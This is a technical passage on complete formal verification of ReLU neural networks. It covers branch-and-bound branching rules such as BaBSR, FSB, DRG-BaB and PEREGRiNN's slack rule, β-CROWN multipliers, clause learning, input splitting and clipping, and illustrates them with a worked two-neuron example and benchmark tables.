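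Reversing the weights made performance worse, again mainly beyond 1.2 seconds. This is the most direct evidence for pushing slack towards the input, because the reversed version has the same set of weights and the same constraints, and differs only in where the slack goes. PEREGRiNN still conditioned the earliest layers first, so it chose among neurons from which the reversed objective had removed much of the slack.

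The gain over feasibility alone is harder to interpret. All four versions used slack to choose the next neuron, and without an objective this slack comes from an arbitrary point. The result therefore shows that PEREGRiNN's rule for choosing neurons works better with a point selected by the penalty, but a verifier with a different rule might gain less. If the code omits the triangle's upper inequality, as the printed program does, the feasibility version would be at a further disadvantage because nothing would keep the slacks small.

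The experiment did not include the worst-case margin or the true relaxation error. It shows that a weighted slack penalty is better than no objective on these MNIST networks. It does not show whether the penalty is better than maximising the violation, which also identified the right neuron in the running example.

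## Choosing which neuron to condition next

The order in which a complete verifier conditions neurons greatly affects its running time but not its verdict. A split that does not improve the bound replaces one problem with two that are about as hard.

### Three nodes or five

In the running example, the relaxed maximum of f is 2.0 and the verifier has to prove that f stays below 1.3. Suppose it conditions the first neuron. The second neuron keeps its triangle, and the two cases give:

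- first neuron active, h1 = x1 + x2: f ≤ 0.1 + 0.05 x1 + 0.95 x2 ≤ 1.1
- first neuron inactive, h1 = 0: f ≤ 0.1 − 0.95 x1 − 0.05 x2 ≤ 1.1

Both bounds are below 1.3, so the proof takes three nodes: the original problem and its two cases. Starting with the second neuron gives:

- second neuron active, h2 = x1 − x2: f ≤ 1 − 0.4(x1 − x2) ≤ 1.0
- second neuron inactive, h2 = 0: f ≤ 1 − 0.5(x1 − x2) ≤ 2.0

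The active case is safe because x1 − x2 cannot be negative there. The inactive case still contains the point (−1, 1), where the bound is 2.0, as it was before the split. The verifier then has to condition the first neuron inside this case, which lowers the maximum to 1.0 on both sides and completes the proof in five nodes.

Basic bound propagation would need seven because it ignores the constraint x1 ≥ x2. Its bound for the active case is 1.8, so it has to split that case too. In larger networks, a verifier that conditions ten unhelpful neurons before a helpful one can end up solving the same remaining problem 1,024 times.

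Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the two triangles are identical and the bounds on z can't be used to choose between the neurons here. But at (−1, 1), where the relaxation reaches 2.0, the relaxation error is 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second. The first neuron also has ten times the second's weight in f.

Some early verifiers used neither fact to choose a neuron. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) reports that Planet had no rule for ranking neurons, and that Reluplex split the ones whose values it had repaired most often.

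### The neuron with the most slack

PEREGRiNN conditions the neuron with the most slack in the earliest unconditioned layer, skipping neurons whose output is already correct. Ranking the neurons takes almost no time because the solver has already computed h and z for each one.

In the running example, the penalty leaves only the first neuron with an incorrect output, so PEREGRiNN conditions it and finishes in three nodes. Without an objective, the solver might return a point where the second neuron has more slack, and the search would then take five nodes under the same rule.

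The slack rule has no term for a neuron's influence on the output, but the penalty partly makes up for this. The real network's output never exceeds 1.0, so a false violation occurs only if relaxation error raises the output by 0.3. An error of 0.3 on the first neuron is enough. The second neuron would need an error of 3, but its triangle relaxation allows at most 1. Minimising the total slack therefore tends to leave the error on neurons where a little slack changes the output a lot.

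Starting with the earliest layer can also help, because fixing an early neuron can tighten the bounds on later ones. In the two-layer version of the example, the output is h4 = ReLU(f − 1) and the property is h4 < 0.3. Conditioning the first neuron lowers the bound on f to 1.1 in both cases. If the verifier then recomputes the bounds on z4, it finds that h4 is at most 0.1, and the proof takes three nodes. Conditioning the fourth neuron first proves the property only in the inactive case. The active case still allows f = 2.0, so the verifier must also condition the first neuron, for a total of five nodes.

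The drawback is that PEREGRiNN cannot jump to a later layer, even if the neuron with the most slack in the whole network is there. The layer weights make this situation less likely, but Khedr and colleagues acknowledge that it can still occur.

To test the rule, they compared it with choosing a neuron at random and choosing the neuron with the smallest slack, using the same 200 MNIST cases as in the test of the penalty. The largest-slack rule settled more cases within a given time limit than either alternative. Compared with the alternatives, it also had more cases that needed fewer than 25 solver calls and far fewer that needed 250 to 350.

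The comparison with random choice shows that slack is useful for choosing which neuron to condition. It is more informative than the comparison with choosing the smallest slack, which deliberately reverses the ranking. The experiment did not include a rule based on gradients or estimated bounds, so it does not show how slack compares with the rules that other verifiers use.

### Influence on the output

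Neurify ranks neurons by the gradient of the output, which measures how much the output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. In the running example, the gradients with respect to h1 and h2 are 1 and 0.1, so this rule picks the first neuron. One backward pass computes the gradients for the whole network.

A gradient does not measure how loose a neuron's triangle relaxation is. If a neuron's bounds are −0.01 and 5, its relaxation error never exceeds 0.01, so conditioning it will usually gain little even if the gradient is large.

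BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, combines the two quantities to estimate how much a split would improve the bound. When backward propagation uses a neuron's upper line, it adds a constant to the bound. That constant is the neuron's coefficient c multiplied by −lu/(u − l), the largest relaxation error its triangle allows. Conditioning the neuron removes the constant. It also changes how much of the neuron's bias b reaches the output, from a share of u/(u − l) to all of it in the active case or none in the inactive case. Written for an upper bound on f, the score is

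| min(ucb/(u − l), lcb/(u − l)) − lu max(c, 0)/(u − l) |,

where the minimum takes the less favourable of the two changes in the bias term.

Both unstable neurons in the running example have a bias of 0 and a largest error of 1, so their scores are just their coefficients, 1 and 0.1. The actual improvements in the bound, judged by the worse of the two cases, are 0.9 and 0. The scores differ from the improvements because conditioning a neuron also changes the coefficients that propagation passes back to earlier layers, which BaBSR ignores by assuming that the rest of the bound stays the same. Including that effect would take up to two backward passes per neuron, whereas BaBSR scores all the neurons in one pass.

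The approximation seems to get worse as the search goes deeper. On an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues found BaBSR much faster than a mixed-integer solver on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest ones. They suspect the scores stop reflecting the real improvements after many splits. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR stayed ahead throughout. Each linear program took more than 5 seconds, so the search could make at most a tenth as many splits before the time limit. This fits their explanation, although the networks also differed in size.

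BaBSR has more trouble when the neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, because conditioning one of them may then settle others. Swisa and Katz give a small example with two neurons whose pre-activations are 2x1 and x1 − x2, where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. If the first of these is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 is also at most 0 and one split has settled both neurons. (They add that conditioning the other neuron never settles this one. But its active case requires x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, which makes 2x1 non-negative.)

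BaBSR's formula leaves out such effects. BaBSR was among the worst of the ReLU-splitting methods on a set of synthetic networks that Bunel and colleagues built with highly correlated layers. It did better in a version that used linear programs to tighten one layer's bounds after each split.

### Trying the splits before choosing

A more accurate approach is to compute the bounds for both cases of each split and keep the best candidate. Integer programming solvers use this method, called strong branching. With 500 unstable neurons, each decision would take 1,000 bound computations. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), uses BaBSR's scores to shortlist neurons and computes bounds only for those.

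The choice of neuron also depends on how the verifier combines the two bounds for each candidate. In the running example, the linear program gives bounds of 1.1 and 1.1 for the first neuron, and 1.0 and 2.0 for the second. Comparing each neuron's worse (larger) bound correctly selects the first neuron, whereas comparing the better bounds would select the second. FSB favours neurons whose split improves both bounds.

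The time needed to simulate splits depends on the bounding method. A shortlist of ten neurons requires 20 bound computations. At the speeds that Xu and colleagues measured in 2020, these would take about 18 seconds with linear programs and a tenth of a second with tuned propagation on a GPU. Simulated splits therefore suit verifiers based on propagation much better than they suit PEREGRiNN.

Akinwande and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a version of FSB with an adjustable shortlist by default. A short list makes each decision much faster and usually only slightly worse. They also describe a related rule for activation functions other than ReLU and extend BaBSR's idea to networks that control physical systems, where the verifier can split the range of a system's state as well as a neuron.

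### Scoring the error where the proof fails

DRG-BaB, which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2026, is the closest relative of PEREGRiNN's rule among verifiers based on propagation. It also looks at relaxation error at a particular point, but it multiplies the error by the neuron's influence. The name refers to the "directional relaxation gap" that it measures. For each subproblem, the verifier takes these steps:

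1. Compute a linear bound on the output by backward propagation.
2. Find the corner of the input box where this bound is worst, and run the real network there. If the output is unsafe, stop.
3. For each unstable neuron that the bound replaced by its upper line, measure the height of that line above the true ReLU output at this input.
4. Multiply the height by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and condition the neuron with the highest score.

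In the running example, the corner is (−1, 1). The first neuron has a coefficient of 1 and an error of 1, so its score is 1. The second has a coefficient of 0.1 and an error of 0, so its score is 0. Computing the scores takes little extra computation because propagation has already produced the coefficients and the corner.

Li and colleagues use an example they call "wide but tight" to show why this matters. Neuron A has bounds of −2 and 18, neuron B has bounds of −4 and 4, and both have an output weight of 1. At the spurious counterexample, A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0. A's upper line is at 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9 there and its true output is 8, so the error is 1. B's upper line is at 2 and its true output is 0, so the error is 2. A rule based on the width of the bounds would choose A, but conditioning B removes twice as much error.

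The example shows a weakness of rules based on width, but not of BaBSR. The largest errors that the two triangles allow are 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so if both biases are zero, BaBSR also chooses B. If B's bounds were −3 and 3, BaBSR would prefer A, by 1.8 to 1.5, while DRG-BaB would still prefer B, by 1.5 to 1.

DRG-BaB gives a score of 0 to any neuron for which the bound uses the lower line. Li and colleagues argue that tuning can adjust the slope of a lower line, but only a split can lower the upper one. This argument is exact for a network with one hidden layer. If raising a neuron's output would lower f, the linear program that maximizes f sets that output to max(0, z), with no error, and fully tuned slopes give the same bound as the linear program. The argument is only approximate for deeper networks, because a neuron can affect the network's output through several paths.

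Li and colleagues compared their rule, which ignores the lower lines, with a version that counted both kinds of error on three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep. On the problems that both versions solved, ignoring the lower lines reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The version that counted both errors needed fewer branches on only one problem.

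The comparison with other rules was less one-sided. All three rules in the table ran inside α,β-CROWN. Each entry gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time.

| Benchmark | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
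| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

Most of the problems on Deep needed hardly any branching with either rule (the medians are 1 and 0). A few hard problems account for the fall in the mean from 1,699 to 8, and the average time fell by less than 3 seconds.

On Wide, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but its mean branch count was much higher. A few failures could explain this. In another test on the same network, half the runs visited more than 980,000 branches. The benchmark has about 100 problems, so two extra runs of that size would account for the whole gap. DRG-BaB timed out slightly more often than BaBSR, on 4% of problems compared with 3%.

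FSB needed the fewest branches on all four benchmarks and had the lowest mean time on all but Deep, where DRG-BaB was faster. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference rather than a direct competitor because it requires more computation per decision, but total time matters more to someone choosing a rule.

Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately. Replacing the propagation coefficients with ordinary gradients of the real network at the counterexample raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 310,939 on Deep and from 52,884 to 695,209 on Wide. Ordinary gradients fail because they are zero for inactive neurons. At (−1, 1) in the running example, z2 is negative and z1 is exactly 0, where deep-learning software normally sets the ReLU's gradient to 0. The gradients of f with respect to both pre-activations are therefore 0, so the rule cannot rank one neuron above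 the other.

The point at which the errors were measured mattered less on Deep than on Wide. Measuring them at the centre of the input box instead of at the counterexample gave 11 branches on Deep, almost as few as before, but 79,847 on Wide. Using the constant term of the upper line, which doesn't depend on the point, gave 11,385 branches on Deep and 96,097 on Wide.

### Rules that learn from experience

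Pseudo-impact, a rule in the verifier Marabou, chooses the next neuron using information from the local search DeepSoI. Marabou keeps an estimate of how strongly each neuron has affected the total relaxation error during that search and conditions the neuron with the greatest estimated effect.

A neuron can strongly affect this total even when splitting it would not help. In the running example, switching the second neuron's assumed phase in the cost changes the minimum total by 0.6, while switching the first neuron's does not change it. If we measured impact by this change, the rule would start with the second neuron, which is the wrong one.

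A branching rule can also be learned from separate training problems. In 2019, Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to imitate strong branching. The learned rule avoids computing all the bounds during the search, but it requires training in advance and may not generalize to different networks. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* found FSB, which needs no training, competitive with this approach.

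In December 2025, Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to choose neurons when checking many properties of the same network. Their program takes as input each neuron's bounds and its scores under several existing rules, along with the search depth and the number of splits so far. It chooses a neuron and which phase to examine first. After the verifier finishes the search below that choice, the program receives a penalty equal to the number of splits made there divided by 2^k − 1, the most splits that k unfixed neurons could have required.

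The penalty barely distinguishes good decisions from bad ones near the top of the search. With 50 unfixed neurons, a choice that leads to a million splits receives a penalty of about one billionth, which is close to the penalty for a perfect choice. This may be one reason learning from scratch did not work. Swisa and Katz first trained the program on decisions made by existing rules and then let it explore. Training took about two hours for each set of properties and used roughly 5% of the queries.

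Tests of the new rule ran in Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The safety queries cover four of the system's original safety requirements, and the robustness queries check whether the advice stays the same near a given input. Polarity, one of the existing rules for choosing a neuron, gives priority to neurons whose bounds are evenly balanced around 0.

| Rule | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
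|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule narrowly came first on both sets. It solved four more safety queries than polarity, and because each timeout counts as a full hour, those four are enough to explain the whole difference in average time. All the rules used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of the search, so the experiment did not test the learned rule on the decisions that affect the most subproblems.

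### Looking two splits ahead

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, from July 2026, focuses on those early decisions. Where FSB tries one split for each candidate, lookahead also tries a second split inside each of the two resulting cases, using a faster rule to pick the second neuron. It then scores the candidate by the results after the second split. In Marabou, the verifier considers ten candidates, so each decision takes about 60 rounds of bound propagation. It uses lookahead only on the top five levels and then returns to the faster rule.

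Marabou's score counts the neurons that become stable after a split. If one case settles a neurons and the other settles b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a single hard case can take up most of the search. α,β-CROWN uses a similar formula to combine estimates of how much the bounds improve.

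The verifier can also keep facts it learns from the trial splits. Every real input belongs to one of the two cases, so if a neuron's lower bound is at least 0 in both, the neuron is active throughout the subproblem and doesn't need its own split. On the NN4Sys benchmark, which comes from networks used in computer systems, keeping these facts reduced Marabou's average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds but didn't change the number of problems solved.

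The table shows how many problems Marabou solved within 30 minutes. Problems in the NAP benchmark concern large input regions defined by patterns of neuron activity. The table lists the MNIST networks by number of layers and neurons per layer.

| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
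| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The largest gain, from 30 to 47 problems solved on NAP, depends heavily on the settings. With lookahead on four or six levels instead of five, Marabou solved only 36. Some of the gain probably comes from a lucky choice of settings, although every version solved more than BaBSR alone. Pseudo-impact did badly on ACAS Xu, but in the table it solved more problems than BaBSR on two of the larger MNIST networks.

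Lookahead saves time mainly on hard problems. On one easy NAP problem, it increased the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on trial splits. On a hard NN4Sys problem, it spent 7 seconds on trial splits and reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, the main benefit of lookahead over FSB was speed. Across six sets of image problems, lookahead solved only two more in total, but it was between 15% and 24% faster on average on problems that needed a search. The gain is modest, but FSB was already a strong rule, and lookahead improved on it on every set.

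### When local error is a good guide

Choosing a neuron by its relaxation error at a single point works well when a few neurons cause the failure and the verifier has to rule out that point. Both conditions hold in the running example, and the results on CIFAR-10 Deep suggest that they often hold there. Accounting for a neuron's influence also helps. DRG-BaB does this by multiplying the error by a coefficient, while PEREGRiNN relies on its penalty to put the slack on influential neurons.

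A single point is a less reliable guide when many points violate the property in the relaxation, because removing one of them may barely change the bound. DRG-BaB's corner can also be unstable because it depends only on the sign of each input's coefficient. If a coefficient is close to 0, a tiny change in the relaxation can move the corner to the opposite side of the box. These weaknesses may explain the few very large searches on Wide. BaBSR's score covers the whole triangle and does not depend on the corner, so it is less precise but also less sensitive to such changes.

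Simulating splits has worked best overall when the verifier can compute bounds quickly and the problem is hard enough to justify the extra computation. Simulated splits help most near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects every subproblem below it. On problems that need only a few splits, a score that takes almost no extra computation, such as BaBSR's or DRG-BaB's, is usually enough.

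PEREGRiNN's rule is harder to rank, because no experiment has compared it with BaBSR, DRG-BaB or FSB inside the same verifier. PEREGRiNN's linear programs are too slow for it to simulate many splits, but the solver's multipliers could provide a measure of influence without extra computation, since they show how much each constraint limits the objective. In the penalised program for the running example, the multipliers on the upper inequalities are 2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so ranking by multiplier selects the same neuron as ranking by slack. Combining the two measures might help when several neurons have similar slacks.

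## Running the search over neuron phases

Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound, a search that bounds a problem, splits it if the bound does not settle it, and repeats this on the parts. The rule for choosing which neuron to split affects the number of parts, while the rest of the search determines how long each part takes and how much the verifier can reuse between parts.

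### The loop

Tools differ in the details, but the search generally follows these steps:

1. **Look for a counterexample.** Run the real network on some inputs from the region. If one violates the property, return "unsafe".
2. **Bound.** Compute l and u for every hidden neuron, relax the unstable ones, and bound the output or solve the linear program.
3. **Prune.** If the relaxed network cannot enter the unsafe set, discard the subproblem and go to step 7.
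4. **Test the relaxed solution.** Run its input through the real network. If the output is unsafe, return "unsafe".
5. **Condition.** Choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one for each phase. Keep one for later.
6. **Recompute the bounds** of the other subproblem with its new constraint, and return to step 3.
7. **Backtrack.** Take a subproblem kept earlier, recompute its bounds, and return to step 3. If none is left, return "safe".

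In the running example, step 1 finds nothing, and the relaxed solution at (−1, 1) is spurious. The verifier conditions the first neuron, prunes the active case, backtracks to the inactive case, prunes that too, and returns "safe".

### What a fixed phase adds, and why the loop ends

Fixing a neuron as active replaces its triangle inequalities with h = z and z ≥ 0, and fixing it as inactive replaces them with h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The equation removes the relaxation for that neuron, and the inequality limits the subproblem to inputs that produce the chosen phase. The inequality can also determine the phases of correlated neurons, which then need no splits.

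Each split reduces the number of unstable neurons by at least one, so a path through the search has at most N splits, where N is the initial number of unstable neurons. The search tree therefore has at most 2^(N+1) − 1 nodes, which is seven in the running example. Once no unstable neurons remain, the linear program contains no relaxation, so either it is infeasible and the verifier prunes the subproblem, or its solution is a real violation.

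### Finding violations early

PEREGRiNN's initial search samples the input polytope uniformly with the Volesti library. This works for any input polytope and needs no gradients, but uniform samples rarely come close to the extremes of a region with many inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of 784 pixel changes, each between −ε and ε. Its maximum is 784ε, but its standard deviation over uniform samples is ε√(784/3), or about 16ε, so a typical sample gets only about 2% of the way to the maximum.

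Later tools use gradient attacks such as PGD. PGD starts at some input, computes how the violation changes with each pixel, moves every pixel in the direction that increases the violation, and resets any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. If the violation is the sum of the pixel changes, one large enough step reaches the maximum, but real networks are not linear, so attacks take many steps. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 200 steps in one comparison and ran the verifiers only on images for which the attack found no violation.

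In the running example, an attack that starts at (0.5, 0) computes a gradient of (0.1, 0.9) and moves to (1, 1), where f has its true maximum of 1.0. The attack does not prove that this is the maximum, so the verifier still has to.

### One subproblem at a time, or thousands

PEREGRiNN searches depth first, finishing everything below one phase of a conditioned neuron before it tries the other. It picks neurons from the earliest unconditioned layer. If symbolic interval analysis settles any phases, Khedr and colleagues add them to the linear program as further equations. When the analysis or the linear program proves a subproblem safe, the search backtracks and reverses the phase of a neuron it has already conditioned.

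This takes little memory, since at most one subproblem is waiting for each neuron on the current path. However, PEREGRiNN processes subproblems one after another, and most need a call to the linear programming solver. A poor early choice can also make the search spend all its time on a safe case while the other case contains a violation.

Propagation-based verifiers keep a list of open subproblems, take a batch from it, split each subproblem in the batch, and bound the results together on a GPU. Every subproblem uses the same network weights, so the whole batch can go through the same matrix multiplications. The list can grow to millions of entries, and some of the work is unnecessary if one subproblem contains a violation.

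### A multiplier for each fixed phase

Plain propagation cannot pass on the constraint that a split adds, as Akinwande and colleagues note, and batching does not fix this. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced, gives each fixed neuron a multiplier β ≥ 0. For an upper bound on f, the verifier adds βz if the neuron is active and −βz if it is inactive. Neither term can be negative within the subproblem, so the result is still an upper bound. GCP-CROWN later extended the idea to cutting planes.

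Suppose the second neuron of the running example is active. Plain propagation gives

f ≤ 1 − 0.4(x1 − x2),

which reaches 1.8 at (−1, 1), where the neuron is really inactive. Adding β(x1 − x2) gives

f ≤ 1 − (0.4 − β)(x1 − x2),

whose maximum on the square is 1 + 2|0.4 − β|. With β = 0.4 this is 1.0, which proves the case without another split.

The verifier tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the phase constraints, if both methods use the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

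The multipliers can also expose phases that no input produces together. Imagine another neuron with pre-activation −x1 − x2 − 1. It cannot be active when the first neuron is, because one phase requires x1 + x2 ≤ −1 and the other x1 + x2 ≥ 0. If both neurons have the same multiplier β, the added terms sum to

β(x1 + x2) + β(−x1 − x2 − 1) = −β.

The bound therefore falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier can prune the subproblem once the bound drops below the threshold. This makes the search complete without the linear programming check that Xu and colleagues needed.

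Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 properties for each of several CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program (BaBSR) | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Tuned propagation without phase constraints | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
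| β-CROWN, splitting by BaBSR's rule | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 6 s; 205; 0% |

The times for the first two methods come from earlier papers, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap. On Deep, β-CROWN visited less than a tenth as many subproblems as propagation without the constraints. On Base it visited more, probably because a property that times out adds as many subproblems as the verifier can process in an hour. β-CROWN took about 0.4 milliseconds per subproblem on Base, compared with 2.3 seconds for the linear program.

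### Learning from failed branches

Plain branch and bound does not record why a pruned subproblem was safe. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that records the reason as a clause, which is a list of phase choices, at least one of which must hold in any violation. NeuralSAT adapts DPLL(T), the algorithm behind modern solvers for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Each neuron has a true-or-false variable for its phase. The verifier chooses a phase, works out which others follow from the clauses, and uses propagation and linear programming to check whether a violation is still possible. If not, it adds a clause and backtracks.

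Suppose the search in the running example first fixes the second neuron as inactive and then the first as active. This subproblem is safe, so any violation must satisfy the clause "the second neuron is active or the first is inactive". BICCOS expresses such clauses as cuts. This one excludes only the combination that the search has just ruled out. But fixing the first neuron as active gives a bound of 1.1, which is enough for the proof without fixing the second, so the shorter clause "the first neuron is inactive" also holds. The case with the first neuron inactive gives the clause "the first neuron is active". These two clauses contradict each other, which proves the property without examining the second neuron's active phase.

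Shorter clauses exclude more combinations, but the verifier has to show that the conflict doesn't depend on the phases it leaves out. In a network this small, that extra work would take more time than it saves. It can save time overall in a large search, where the same few phases may conflict in thousands of branches.

NeuralSAT also restarts when the search seems stuck. It undoes every phase choice but keeps the clauses, so it can try the neurons in a different order without repeating earlier failures. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified on a hard benchmark by 53%. The original search was sequential, but according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), a later version searches in parallel.

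### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also halve the range of an input. This splits the input region into two smaller boxes, which every bounding method can use directly, and it shrinks the ranges of many hidden neurons at once. Input splitting works well when the network has few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would give about 10^236. *Clip-and-Verify* splits inputs for ACAS Xu and some control systems, and neurons for image classifiers.

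Splitting neurons can be better than splitting inputs, even with only two inputs. In the running example, the verifier needs 11 nodes to prove the property when it halves x1 and x2 alternately, but only three when it splits the first neuron. Most of the extra splits are near (−1, 1), where the bound is loosest.

Input splitting may also never finish if the property holds with no margin. Suppose the verifier must prove that f never exceeds 1.0, which is true. In a small box of side d at the corner (−1, 1), the triangle gives a bound of 1 + d/2. This is above 1.0 however small the box becomes, so the verifier keeps splitting. Splitting neurons proves the claim after at most seven nodes. If there is a margin, input splitting finishes because the relaxation error shrinks with the boxes.

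### Shrinking subproblems with known constraints

Propagation produces linear inequalities that most verifiers use once, to get a number, and then discard. *Clip-and-Verify*, published in December 2025, uses them to remove inputs that cannot contain a violation. In the running example, the first pass gives f ≤ 1.1 − 0.45x1 + 0.45x2. A violation needs f ≥ 1.3, so it can only occur where x2 − x1 is at least 0.44. Since x2 is at most 1 and x1 is at least −1, the search can shrink the square to

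−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.56 and −0.56 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.

Bounding the network again on this smaller box lowers the maximum from 2.0 to 1.78. Two more rounds lower it to 1.51 and then 1.22, which proves the property without any split. In practice the verifier alternates clipping with splitting.

Shrinking the box in this way is called relaxed clipping, and it takes one short formula per input. Complete clipping instead uses the inequality directly to tighten each hidden neuron's bounds. In the example, the second neuron's pre-activation is x1 − x2. The inequality x2 − x1 ≥ 0.44 means that this is at most −0.44, so the neuron is inactive. Relaxed clipping alone leaves its upper bound at 1.11. Complete clipping is more precise but requires solving a small optimisation problem for each neuron.

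When the verifier splits neurons, the constraints come from the fixed phases. In the paper's example, the pre-activations are x1 − 7x2 + 6 and 5x1 − x2 − 7, with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. Fixing the first neuron as inactive shrinks the box to about 6% of its area, and the second neuron is inactive everywhere in the smaller box.

The table lists the number of subproblems and the total time for three benchmarks with input splitting. LSNC contains neural controllers. The relaxed version clips after each split, so each half gets its own smaller box.

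| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys it took almost twice as long as no clipping. The time saved on ACAS Xu is probably smaller than the table shows, because the paper's breakdown by instance implies a total of about 160 seconds without clipping, rather than 281. Most instances took about one second with or without clipping, and the benefit came from two hard ones. Clipping reduced one from 5.5 million subproblems to 0.1 million, and solved the other, which had timed out without it, in 7 seconds.

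The gain was clearer on a property of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days. It took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, clipping with neuron splitting raised the number of properties that β-CROWN verified from 119 to 126, out of at most 168, and reduced the average number of subproblems per verified property from 1,536 to 153.

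### Which subproblem to visit next

If a property is false, the verifier can stop at the first real violation, so it helps to visit the subproblems most likely to contain one early. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) does this in a verifier called Oliva, which ranks subproblems by how far the relaxed output enters the unsafe set and by how many neurons the search has fixed. A subproblem with more fixed neurons contains less relaxation, so an apparent violation there is more likely to be real.

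One version of Oliva always takes the highest-ranked subproblem. The other uses simulated annealing, which often accepts lower-ranked subproblems at first and less often as the search goes on. This helps when the ranking is misleading, and running it again with a different random seed may find a violation that an earlier run missed. In tests on 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the greatest benefit on unsafe problems.

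The order of the subproblems matters much less when the property is true, because the verifier must settle all of them anyway. It can still have some effect if the verifier learns clauses or cuts, since one learned early may shorten later branches.

The verifier may skip some subproblems. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that bounds usually improve along each path until the proof succeeds. Their tool, BMiner, therefore fixes the phases of several neurons at once, increasing the number until it reaches a subproblem it can prove safe. It then searches back for the earliest point on the path where the proof works, because a proof with fewer fixed phases covers more combinations. A second version predicts that point from how fast the bound has been improving.

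The assumption usually holds. For four of the five networks tested, more than 97% of the paths in α,β-CROWN's search trees had bounds that never got worse. For the fifth, 72% did. The bound can get worse because the verifier tunes the slopes separately for each subproblem.

BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most. On safe problems, even perfect predictions would save only just under half the visits, because slightly more than half the nodes in a finished search tree are subproblems that the verifier must prove safe.

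### Signs that a search is failing

A long search is not necessarily a failing one, but some patterns suggest that more time alone will not help.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bound barely changes from one split to the next | Loose bounds on hidden neurons, or poorly chosen neurons | Tighten the hidden bounds, add cuts or change the selection rule |
| The list of open subproblems keeps growing | Most new subproblems survive bounding | Use tighter bounds, or split inputs if there are only a few |
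| Violations remain after many phases are fixed, but none is real | No input produces those phases together | Add multipliers or check with a linear program |
| The same few phases fail in many branches | The search is repeating proofs | Learn clauses and restart |
| Spurious counterexamples come very close to real violations | The property may be false | Start attacks from those inputs and visit their subproblems first |
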